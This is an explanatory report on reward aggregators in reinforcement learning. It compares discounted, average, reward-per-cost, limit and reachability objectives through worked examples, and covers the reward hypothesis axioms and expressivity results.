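# Reward aggregators in reinforcement learning: reachability, variable discounting, reward per cost and limit objectives

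## Markov decision processes, reward sequences and aggregators

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. When the interaction has no fixed end, one run produces an infinite list of rewards. One list may be better early and another better late, so the agent needs a rule, called an aggregator, that turns each list into a single number to maximise. Most work in reinforcement learning uses the discounted sum, in which a reward's weight shrinks by the same factor with each step of delay. Other aggregators are used for other aims, such as reaching a goal, earning the most reward per unit of cost, or keeping the reward high forever after some point.

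### The model

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Both sets are finite unless stated otherwise. In the lecture notes *Objectives*, Van Roy (2025) models a queue as an MDP in which the state is the number of customers waiting and the action is fast or slow service.

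A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps each possible history to a probability distribution over actions. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. "Serve fast whenever more than five customers wait" is both stationary and deterministic. "Serve fast on every tenth step" is deterministic but not stationary, because the agent has to count steps.

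An MDP, a policy π and a starting state s together fix the probabilities of everything that can happen in a run. Each run has its reward sequence r₀, r₁, r₂, …, where rₜ is the reward for the action at step t. (Some authors number the first reward r₁; nothing hangs on it.) If f is the aggregator, then f(r₀, r₁, r₂, …) is a random number, because the run is random. The value of the policy is the expectation of that number:

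V(s) = E[ f(r₀, r₁, r₂, …) ], for runs that start in s and follow π.

The optimal value is the least upper bound of the values of all policies, and an optimal policy is one that attains it. An optimal policy may not exist. Van Roy gives the example of a single decision with actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a, so there is always a better action. Such cases are much rarer with finitely many states and actions.

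### Reward, aggregator and the treatment of chance

Three choices go into an objective, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The reward function scores a single step. For Tetris, Van Roy suggests either scoring each action by the number of rows it clears, or giving a large penalty to the action that ends the game and zero to every other action. The aggregator combines the scores of all the steps in one run. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose changing an agent's behaviour by changing the aggregator instead of the reward function.

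*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) formalises the separation. A labelling function attaches a "feature" to each state and action, and the objective maps an infinite sequence of features to a number. One can then define the discounted sum once, independently of any environment, and supply a new reward function for each environment. The features need not be single numbers, which matters for two of the alternatives below. Reward per unit of cost needs a reward and a cost at every step, and variable discounting needs a reward and a discount factor.

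Because of chance, the same policy produces runs with different scores, so we need a way to summarise them. The standard summary is the expectation. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) pairs four ways of combining rewards with four "risk measures", including the expectation, the expectation minus a multiple of the variance, and an average over only the worst outcomes. Suppose one policy yields a discounted sum of 10 or 0 with equal probability and another always yields 4. The first policy has the higher expectation, 5 against 4, but the second has the better worst outcome, 4 against 0. Both comparisons use the same aggregator, the discounted sum. All the objectives below use the expectation.

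The order of aggregating and averaging also matters. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the rewards of a two-step run are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the aggregator is the maximum. Every run scores 1, so the value is 1. Averaging the rewards first gives an expected reward of ½ at each step, and the maximum is then ½. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximising peak reward, by Quah and Quek in 2006, swapped the order in this way and so optimised the wrong quantity.

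"Aggregator" and "aggregation" have different meanings in different papers. This report follows Tang and colleagues, who use "aggregation" for the rule that combines rewards. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, use the word for the treatment of chance and call the combining rule the return. In economics, an aggregator is usually a function of two arguments that combines today's payoff with a summary of the future. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, study one of these, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) aggregator, and handle chance with a separate operator, the certainty equivalent.

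### The discounted sum

For a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, the discounted sum of a reward sequence is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the discounted sum is at most R/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so every policy gets a finite score. For example, a constant reward of 1 with γ = 0.9 adds up to 10.

The sum has a simple recursive structure. Call it D, and take the factor γ out of everything after the first term:

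D(r₀, r₁, r₂, …) = r₀ + γ D(r₁, r₂, r₃, …).

Now take expectations on both sides. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and by the Markov property the rest of the run depends on the past only through the next state s′. The expected discounted sum of what remains is then just the value of s′. For a stationary, deterministic policy this gives

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

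where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the example with constant reward it reads V = 1 + 0.9V, which again gives 10. The optimal value satisfies a similar equation, with the best action in place of the policy's action:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

The recursion holds for this aggregator combined with the expectation, but may not hold for other pairs. Rosas and colleagues derive both equations as special cases of a more general one.

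One reason to discount later rewards is that the agent may stop before it collects them. Suppose that after every step the process stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so the reward rₜ contributes γᵗrₜ on average, and the expected undiscounted total up to the stopping time equals the discounted sum. The agent's lifetime has a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − γ). Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give engine failure and a person shutting a robot down as examples of such stopping. They also note that a constant γ may misdescribe a process whose chance of ending depends on the state or the action. For example, a robot near a staircase is more likely to break than one in the middle of a room.

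The other interpretation of the discount factor is economic. A unit reward t steps away is worth γᵗ now, as if money earned interest at the rate (1 − γ)/γ per step, or about 5.3 per cent when γ = 0.95. Where neither interpretation fits the problem, Dewanto and Gallagher regard the discount factor as artificial, added by the designer rather than part of the environment.

The mean lifetime also gives a rule of thumb for how far ahead the objective looks. According to *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019), a discounted objective considers roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds into the future, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This is only a rough guide. The share of the total weight at step n or later is γⁿ, so about 37 per cent of the weight remains after 100 steps, and it takes about 460 steps for the remainder to fall to one per cent. A reward at step 1,000 has a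 weight of about 0.00004, so only a very large one could affect the choice of policy.

### Total reward and long-run average reward

The total reward is the undiscounted sum r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …. It suits problems that end, such as Van Roy's example of a concert ticket vendor, who earns nothing after the night of the concert. In a problem that never ends, the total is often infinite, and then it can't distinguish better policies from worse ones. For example, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite total. If rewards can be positive or negative, the sum may have no limit at all, as with 1, −1, 1, −1, …, whose partial sums alternate between 1 and 0. Latha and colleagues avoid this by allowing only non-negative rewards for this objective.

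The long-run average reward, or mean payoff, is the limit of the mean of the first n rewards as n grows:

lim (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n.

The average reward distinguishes the two policies above, giving them scores of 1 and 2. Van Roy argues for it with the example of an internet switch that takes up to a hundred million actions a second and whose throughput matters for years. Any sensible discount factor would be extremely close to 1, and there is no clear reason to choose a particular value, so one may as well take the limit. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the expected discounted sum times (1 − γ) approaches the expected average as γ approaches 1.

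The running mean of an arbitrary reward sequence may not converge. If the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the mean keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔. Authors therefore replace the limit with liminf (the lowest level to which the mean keeps returning) or limsup (the highest). The choice rarely matters in finite MDPs. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) explains that some optimal policy is stationary and has a converging average, so all the versions have the same optimal value.

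The average is prefix-independent, which means that changing finitely many rewards at the start of the sequence does not affect it. Every game of Tetris that ends therefore has an average of zero, however many rows the player cleared. Van Roy breaks these ties with a second score, the "relative return", which adds up each reward minus the long-run average.

### The alternatives

In the formulas below, G is the set of goal states, T is the first step at which the agent is in G, cₜ is the cost of step t, and γₜ is the discount factor on the transition into step t.

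| Objective | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P(sₜ is in G for some t) | The probability that the agent ever enters a goal state. |
| Stochastic shortest path (SSP) | minimise E[c₀ + c₁ + … + cₜ, for t < T] | The expected total cost of the steps before the agent reaches the goal. |
| Variable discounting | E[r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₁γ₂r₂ + …] | A discounted sum whose factor may differ from one transition to the next. |
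| Reward per cost | lim E[(r₀ + … + rₙ)/(c₀ + … + cₙ)] | The reward that the agent earns, in the long run, for each unit of cost. |
| Limsup | E[limsup rₜ] | The expectation of the highest reward that occurs infinitely often. |
| Liminf | E[liminf rₜ] | The expectation of the lowest reward that occurs infinitely often. |

Reachability fits the general scheme if goal states give a reward of 1, all other states give 0, and the aggregator takes the largest reward in the run. The expected value is then the probability of reaching the goal. The SSP objective also accounts for the cost of getting there. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, assign an infinite cost to a run that never reaches the goal. Their introductory example is a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train during a strike, and who cares about both the probability of reaching work within 40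 time units and the expected travel time. The same policy need not be best for both objectives.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) uses a form of variable discounting in which the discount factor depends on the current state, the action and the next state. A constant factor gives the ordinary discounted sum. A factor of 0 removes all later rewards from the sum, so it marks the end of an episode even though the environment continues.

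In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024) define the reward-per-cost objective for non-negative rewards and strictly positive costs, using a limsup because the limit may not exist. Their motivating example is a cleaning robot that should collect a lot of rubbish while using little energy. When every cost is 1, the objective is the long-run average reward. When steps differ in length and each step's cost is its duration, the objective is a reward rate, the criterion in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025).

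The sequence 5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … has limsup 1 and liminf 0. The 5 affects neither because it occurs only once. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2008) relates the limsup and liminf to objectives from automata theory for the case where all rewards are 0 or 1. The limsup is then 1 exactly when the agent visits the states with reward 1 infinitely often (a Büchi objective), and the liminf is 1 exactly when the agent, from some step on, stays in those states (a coBüchi objective).

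### Where the objectives came from

Reinforcement learning took the discounted sum and the long-run average from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, queues and inventories. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Bellman studied the discounted sum in 1957, Ronald Howard examined the average in 1960 because the total may be infinite, and David Blackwell returned to discounting in 1962 for the same reason. From economics, they cite Paul Samuelson's 1937 work on time preference. The two objectives are still associated with different fields. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) links the average to manufacturing, scheduling and queueing, and discounting to finance.

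Limit objectives have a different origin, in the gambling theory that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage set out in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. The theory concerns a player who repeatedly chooses among lotteries. The "gambling house" in *A distance for probability spaces, and long-term values in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) is an MDP in this form. Each state has a set of probability distributions, the player picks one, and the next state is drawn from it. Chatterjee and Henzinger credit Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth, who worked in this tradition, with results on limsup and liminf games, including games with infinite state spaces.

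Program verification is another reason to study reachability and limit objectives. An operating system or a network protocol is supposed to run indefinitely. Researchers want to know whether it can ever enter an error state and whether it keeps answering requests, and neither question involves a discount. In that field, "strategy" means policy, "payoff" means aggregator and "mean payoff" means long-run average reward.

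## The same choice scored by each objective

Suppose an agent chooses once among five options, A to E. As an MDP, this is a start state with five actions, each leading into its own loop with no further choices. Nothing is random, so each option has exactly one reward sequence. Every step also has a cost, such as the energy it uses, and option A leads to a goal state.

| Option | Rewards | Cost of each step | Reaches the goal? |
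|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, then 0 for ever | 2 | Yes, after one step |
| B | 1, 2, repeating | 1 | No |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 6, repeating | 2 | No |
| D | 1, 5, repeating | 6 | No |
| E | 2 for ever | 4 | No |

Here are the scores, with the best in each row in bold:

| Objective | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | **10** | 2.67 | 0.80 | 4.67 | 4 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 14.7 | 12.7 | **28.9** | 20 |
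| Long-run average reward | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **3** | 2 |
| Reward per cost | 0 | **1.5** | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Limsup | 0 | 2 | **6** | 5 | 2 |
| Liminf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Reachability | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSP (lowest cost wins) | **2** | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Each option scores best under at least one objective, even though the rewards, the costs and the position of the goal are the same in every row. The objectives differ only in which of these they use and how they combine them. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014) make the same distinction for games in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, where the arena determines how the players play and the payoff function determines what they play for.

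### Discounted sums

A repeating stream has a simple discounted sum. Let c be the discounted sum of its first cycle, which lasts p steps. What follows is the whole stream again, p steps later, so the total S satisfies S = c + γᵖS. Hence S = c/(1 − γᵖ), which gives

- B: (1 + 2γ)/(1 − γ²)
- C: 6γ³/(1 − γ⁴)
- D: (1 + 5γ)/(1 − γ²)
- E: 2/(1 − γ)

For D this is 3.5/0.75 = 4.67 when γ = 0.5, and 5.5/0.19 = 28.9 when γ = 0.9. A scores 10 for any discount factor because its only reward comes immediately.

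With γ = 0.5, the weights sum to only 2, so a stream with the same reward at every step would need a reward of 5 to match A. The other streams all score far lower. A is the right choice for an agent that probably won't run for long, but it gives no reward after the first step, so it is a poor choice for an agent that will.

D overtakes A at γ ≈ 0.731, the positive solution of (1 + 5γ)/(1 − γ²) = 10, or 10γ² + 5γ − 9 = 0. If we read the discount factor as the chance of surviving each step, this is a mean lifetime of about 3.7 steps. A fixed horizon gives nearly the same answer. Latha and colleagues define the total reward until time N as the undiscounted sum of the first N rewards. After three steps A has 10 and D has 7, but after four steps D has 12, and A never catches up. Without a horizon or discount, the total is infinite for B, C, D and E, so A comes last and the other four tie.

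Once D is ahead, it stays ahead for every larger γ below 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) considers such thresholds for policies that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. It also shows that in some MDPs, a second policy with a worse long-run average is also optimal at a particular discount factor above the threshold, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that discount factor could return either policy. That can't happen here, because D is strictly better than every other option above 0.731.

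The preferred choice can switch as γ changes even when neither reward stream ends. The blog post *mdp ex 3 22* (2019) works through an exercise with two streams, one repeating 1, 0 and the other repeating 0, 2. Their discounted sums are 1/(1 − γ²) and 2γ/(1 − γ²), so the first is better for γ below 0.5 and the second for γ above it. An engineer who sets γ to 0.4 to speed up training therefore also makes a reward of 1 now worth more than a reward of 2 one step later.

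Under variable discounting, the options can have different discount factors. Suppose that D runs the equipment hard, so that the equipment survives each step with probability 0.7, compared with 0.9 under the other options. D's score then falls from 28.9 to (1 + 3.5)/(1 − 0.49) = 8.8, which moves it from first place to last. E now has the highest score, 20.

### Average reward and reward per cost

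For a repeating stream, the long-run average is the mean of one cycle, which is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 for D and 6/4 = 1.5 for C. A's running mean after n steps is 10/n, which tends to 0. A's long-run average would be 0 however large its first reward was, whereas with γ = 0.9, any first reward above 28.9 would give A the highest score.

B and C have the same average reward, 1.5 per step. Discounting favours B because its rewards come earlier, and B's lead is close to 2 for every γ near 1. As γ approaches 1, both totals grow without bound, so the lead shrinks relative to them.

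D has the highest average, but it also has the highest cost. Chen and colleagues object to the average because it ignores what the agent spends to earn each reward. Over one cycle, D earns 6 and spends 12, a ratio of 0.5, while B earns 3 and spends 2, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio suits an agent with limited energy and unlimited time. With 120 units of energy, this agent can run for 120 steps on B and earn 180, but on D the energy lasts only 20 steps and it earns 60. The average suits an agent with free energy and limited time, which in 120 steps would earn 360 on D and 180 on B.

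The ratio does not reflect scale. A sixth option that earned 0.01 per step at a cost of 0.005 would have a ratio of 2 and beat B, even though it would earn 150 times less per step. Chen and colleagues warn that a system may maximise its efficiency by "doing useless things", and they add a requirement that the agent keep returning to chosen target states. We can find the best ratio among five options by dividing, but an MDP with many policies needs the method described under "Maximising reward per unit of cost".

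Option A needs some care. If the agent keeps paying 2 per step in the goal state, its ratio after n steps is 10/(2n), which tends to 0. But suppose the costs stop at the goal. Total reward over total cost then stays at 10/2 = 5 for ever, and A beats B on the strength of a single step. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a positive cost at every step. von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, allow zero costs and change the formula instead:

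lim (m → ∞) liminf (l → ∞) (rₘ + … + rₗ)/(1 + cₘ + … + cₗ).

They minimise this ratio, using another cost in place of the reward, but the formula works the same way. The outer limit discards any finite number of initial steps. The 1 prevents division by zero and has no effect when the costs add up to infinity. For A, every reward after the first step is 0, so the score is 0 whether or not the costs continue. B still scores 1.5. Two definitions that give B, C, D and E the same scores can therefore differ on which option is best, depending on how the designer models the goal.

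### Limsup and liminf

C scores highest under the limsup because a reward of 6 keeps recurring, and how often it recurs doesn't affect the score. If the 6 arrived only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, C would still score 6, although its long-run average would be 0. The limsup therefore suits a task in which the agent must repeat some achievement forever, unless the wait between repetitions matters.

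E wins under the liminf because its reward never falls below 2. D alternates between 1 and 5, so it scores 1. Raising the 5 to 1,000 wouldn't help, because only the lowest recurring reward counts. This makes the liminf a natural objective for maintaining a level of service, but also very sensitive to rare faults. If E's reward dropped to 0 once in every thousand steps, its average would fall only from 2 to 1.998, but its liminf would fall to 0, and B and D would tie for first place with 1.

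The limsup and liminf differ from the plain maximum and minimum, which Chatterjee and Henzinger define alongside them. Under the maximum, A scores highest with 10, because one occurrence is enough, but under the limsup it scores 0. A stream that starts with −100 and then has a reward of 2 at every later step has a minimum of −100 and a liminf of 2. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (2010) describes the maximum (strictly, the supremum) as the natural numerical generalisation of reachability.

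### Reaching the goal

A is the only option that reaches the goal, so it is the best choice under both reachability and SSP. Neither objective uses the rewards in the first table, so A would still be the best choice if its first reward were 0 or −10. Reachability doesn't use the costs either.

SSP counts only the costs before the goal, so A's total is 2, the cost of its one step. B has a lower cost per step, but its total grows forever.

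Suppose another route to the goal, F, takes five steps at a cost of 0.3 each. Its total cost is 1.5, so it beats A under SSP, but reachability gives both a score of 1. Reachability would also give 1 to a route that took a million steps. If F failed to reach the goal one time in a thousand, its expected cost would be infinite, because a run that never arrives has infinite cost. A would then win under SSP again, however little F's successful runs cost.

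Under any one of these objectives, the agent can't do better by choosing at random, because the score of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' scores, which can't exceed the best of them. Main and Randour prove more generally that if a randomised policy has a finite expected score, some policy without randomisation does at least as well.

Suppose the designer wants both a probability of at least ½ of reaching the goal and an expected average reward of at least 1.5. No single option meets both demands, but choosing between A and D with a fair coin flip does. Main and Randour show that, for n objectives with finite expectations, such a mixture needs at most n + 1 policies. The coin flip meets the demands only in expectation. In any one run, the agent either reaches the goal and then earns nothing, or earns 3 per step and never reaches it.

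### A smaller example with runs that end

Tang and colleagues make the same point with three policies whose runs end after two or three steps. They score each list of rewards in six ways:

| Policy | Rewards | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Second largest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 1, 3, 5 | **9** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| π₂ | 4, 4 | 8 | **4** | 4 | **4** | **4** | **0** |
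| π₃ | 0, 6 | 6 | 3 | **6** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The range is the largest reward minus the smallest, and a lower range is better here. The first policy has the highest sum partly because its run is longer, and taking the mean removes that advantage. The second is steady, so it wins on the mean, the minimum, the second-largest reward and the range. The third has the highest single reward but comes last or ties for last on every other measure. As with the five streams, a discount factor can change the winner. The discounted sums of the first two policies are 1 + 3γ + 5γ² and 4 + 4γ, so the first is ahead only when γ is above about 0.88.

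Tang and colleagues also train agents with several of these aggregators. Unlike the five streams, the list of rewards in their example ends when the run does. A common alternative is to keep the agent forever in a final state where every reward is 0. The extra zeros don't change the sums, but they lower the second policy's minimum from 4 to 0 and make all three means approach 0.

Option A's average depends on the same modelling decision. Treated as an endless stream, A has an average of 0 and ranks last. Treated as a run that stops after one step, it has a mean of 10, more than three times D's. If the agent returns to the start after each visit to the goal and can choose A again, it earns 10 at a cost of 2 on every step, and A ranks first under both the average and the ratio.

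## Deciding whether a discounted sum is enough

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed to maximize a discounted sum, so a designer should first check whether some reward function and discount factor already express the goal. They nearly always can when the goal is a single known choice. For example, no discount factor made option C the best of the five above, but a designer who wants C can give its steps a reward of 1 and every other step 0. It is harder to find one reward function that ranks many policies correctly or works in environments the designer hasn't seen.

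### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which is that we can treat whatever we mean by a goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals this is true of.

They describe a goal as a set of preferences over finite histories of the agent's observations and actions. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preferences also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The environment limits which lotteries the agent can bring about, but it is not part of the goal's description.

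The first four conditions come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

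Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u on histories whose expectation ranks the lotteries. The amount by which each step raises u can then serve as a reward, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas a Markov reward depends only on the latest step.

Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". Write t·A for a step t followed by the lottery A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires each step t to have a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

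u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse or enlarge it. The axiom is stated only in terms of preferences. For example, when γ(t) = 1, a fair coin flip between t·A and B must be exactly as good as one between t·B and A.

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

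u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is the recursion of the discounted sum, except that the factor may change from step to step. The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such an r and γ exist. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formal version for the proof checker Lean.

Reasonable-sounding goals can break these axioms. Suppose a robot must deliver as many parcels as it can, with at most one expected collision a day. Plan A delivers 5 parcels with no collisions, plan B delivers 8 with 2 collisions, and plan C does nothing. A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But if a fair coin decides between each plan and C, A's mixture delivers 2.5 parcels on average, while B's delivers 4 with one expected collision, which is within the limit. B's mixture is therefore better than A's, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give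 a similar example for constrained problems generally.

A strict priority violates continuity instead. If no number of parcels can justify any added risk of injury, no mixture of "two parcels" and "an injury" is exactly as good as "one parcel". *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such lexicographic goals, which rank outcomes by one criterion first and use the next only to break ties.

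Ranking finite histories by reward per cost, meaning total reward divided by total cost, can break the fifth axiom. Two steps of option B rank above two steps of option D, with ratios of 3/2 and 6/12. Adding a step with no reward and a cost of 10 to the start of each history reverses the order, because the ratios become 3/12 = 0.25 for B and 6/22 ≈ 0.27 for D.

### A broader sum than the usual one

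The theorem allows more than the ordinary discounted sum, so a goal can pass its test without having a fixed discount factor below 1.

One extension is White's transition-dependent discounting, with factors of 0 and 1 allowed. Reachability needs both values. A step in a goal state gets a reward of 1 and a factor of 0, and every other step gets a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. The sum is then 1 if the history contains a goal state and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of having reached the goal. SSP works the same way, with each cost as a negative reward. The ordinary discounted sum requires preferences that satisfy the fifth axiom with the same γ for every step.

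The other extension deals with totals that grow without limit. Let Vₙ be the expected sum of the first n rewards, with any discounts applied. Bowling and colleagues rank policy A at least as high as policy B if, from some n onwards, Vₙ is at least as large for A as for B. When all discount factors equal 1, this covers the long-run average, because the total of a policy with a higher average eventually becomes larger and stays larger.

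The comparison also ranks some policies with equal averages. Options B and C both average 1.5. The running totals of B are 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, and those of C are 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 12. B's total is never lower and is often higher, so B ranks higher. Some pairs remain unranked because neither total stays at or above the other. For example, the running total of 1, −1, 1, −1, … alternates between 1 and 0, while that of ½, 0, 0, … stays at ½.

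### Comparing seventeen ways to specify an objective

A designer who can't use a discounted sum needs to know what the alternatives can express that it can't. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares seventeen ways of specifying an objective, called formalisms. In a given environment, each objective ranks all the stationary policies, with ties allowed. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. The paper determines whether X can express Y for all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms.

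These are some of the results:

| Formalism | A ranking it can express | A ranking it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of a Markov reward | One of two routes is better, although they merge after two steps | Staying put for ever is best, and any chance of leaving is as bad as leaving at once |
| Long-run average reward | Staying put for ever, as above | The two merging routes |
| Formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) | Both of the above | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in an environment without chance |
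| Function of the whole run | All of the above | A probability of at least ½ is good enough, and more is no better |

LTL is a language for statements about infinite runs, such as "the agent never enters this state", and the score is the probability that the statement is true. The general scheme of this report applies a function of the whole run, the aggregator, and takes the expectation. It can express everything the other three can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that it is intractable to optimise in general.

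*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. Under the definition used by Subramani and colleagues, neither can express the other, because the average ignores whatever happens only at the start.

The "staying put" result has a short proof. The agent starts in a state where it can stay or leave permanently for a second state, and its policy leaves with probability α at each step. The probability of never leaving is 1 if α = 0 and 0 if α is positive, however small, because the agent then eventually leaves with probability 1. The long-run average reward gives the same scores if each step in the first state earns a reward of 1.

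The discounted sum can't reproduce this jump. With the same reward, its value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)), which for γ = 0.99 is 100 when α = 0, about 91 when α = 0.001 and 1 when α = 1. Changing the reward doesn't help, because over any fixed number of steps a small enough α almost never makes a difference, and discounting makes the later steps count for little. The value therefore changes continuously as α approaches 0, so if all positive values of α had the same score, α = 0 would have that score too.

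The discounted sum in the example still ranks α = 0 first, so an agent that finds the optimal policy will stay for ever. A designer who is confident of finding the optimum can therefore accept a sum that ranks the best policy first but may not match the rest of the ranking. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings because training often stops short of the optimum, and then the order of the other policies determines what the agent learns to prefer.

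The comparison also covers only constant discount factors, so it doesn't rule out the reachability construction above. And it allows the designer to choose the reward after seeing the environment, including its transition probabilities. This makes the impossibility results strong, but a ranking that counts as expressible may need a different reward in each environment.

### Why a fixed discount factor can't express reachability

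In learning problems, the designer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that any policy optimal for the translated objective also be optimal for the original, whatever the transition probabilities are. An environment with three states shows that no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor γ below 1 meets this requirement for reachability.

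The agent has two actions in its start state. "Wait" moves it to the goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. "Gamble" moves it to the goal or to an inescapable trap, each with probability ½. W(ε) is the discounted score of always waiting, and G is the discounted score of gambling immediately, which doesn't depend on ε.

1. If ε is positive, waiting reaches the goal with probability 1 and gambling with probability ½. A correct objective must have W(ε) > G.
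2. If ε = 0, waiting never reaches the goal. A correct objective must have G > W(0).
3. As ε shrinks to 0, W(ε) approaches W(0), for the same reason as in the previous example. The first condition then gives W(0) ≥ G, which contradicts the second.

The argument requires only that the reward be bounded. For example, suppose the reward is 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise. Then G = ½ and W(ε) = ε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, waiting scores only 0.09, so the agent gambles and fails half the time when it could have been certain of success. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the score of waiting to 0.91, so the agent waits. But with the same γ and ε = 0.00001, waiting scores 0.09 again.

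For each positive ε, then, some γ is high enough, and *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves a result of this kind for a class of logical goals. But the designer needs to know something about the environment to choose γ. The varying factor in the previous construction avoids this problem because it doesn't discount the wait, so waiting scores 1 for every positive ε and 0 for ε = 0.

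This limit affects many other goals. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), reachability is the most basic specification of behaviour over time, and solving it is the core task for a large class of logical goals. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) states that LTL, average reward and safety objectives are also sensitive to tiny changes in probability.

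### Adding memory to the state

When a goal depends on the past, the usual reply is that the designer has left something out of the state. Suppose there are two states, each with actions a and b, both of which lead to the other state. The goal is to take a different action in each state, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

No Markov reward can express this ranking of the policies. In the second state, b is the better action if the agent took a in the first state, and a is better if it took b. The fifth axiom would therefore require b to have both a higher and a lower utility than a in the second state, which is impossible.

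A reward machine removes the conflict. It is a finite automaton that follows the run and changes the reward function according to its own state. Here it only has to store the last action and give a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. In Subramani and colleagues' version, the two acceptable policies score γ/(1 − γ) and the two policies that repeat one action score 0. If the machine's state is added to the environment's state, the reward is Markov again and ordinary algorithms apply.

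The main drawback is that the enlarged environment can have many more states, up to the original number multiplied by the number of memory states. An agent that must visit three rooms in any order needs 2³ = 8 memory states to record which it has visited, so a map with 10,000 positions becomes a problem with 80,000 states. With twenty rooms, there are more than ten billion. The agent also has to observe the memory, since otherwise the same situation would appear to give different rewards at different times. Remembering the whole history would allow any utility function on histories, but the agent would then never visit the same state twice. It could learn only by generalising from similar histories.

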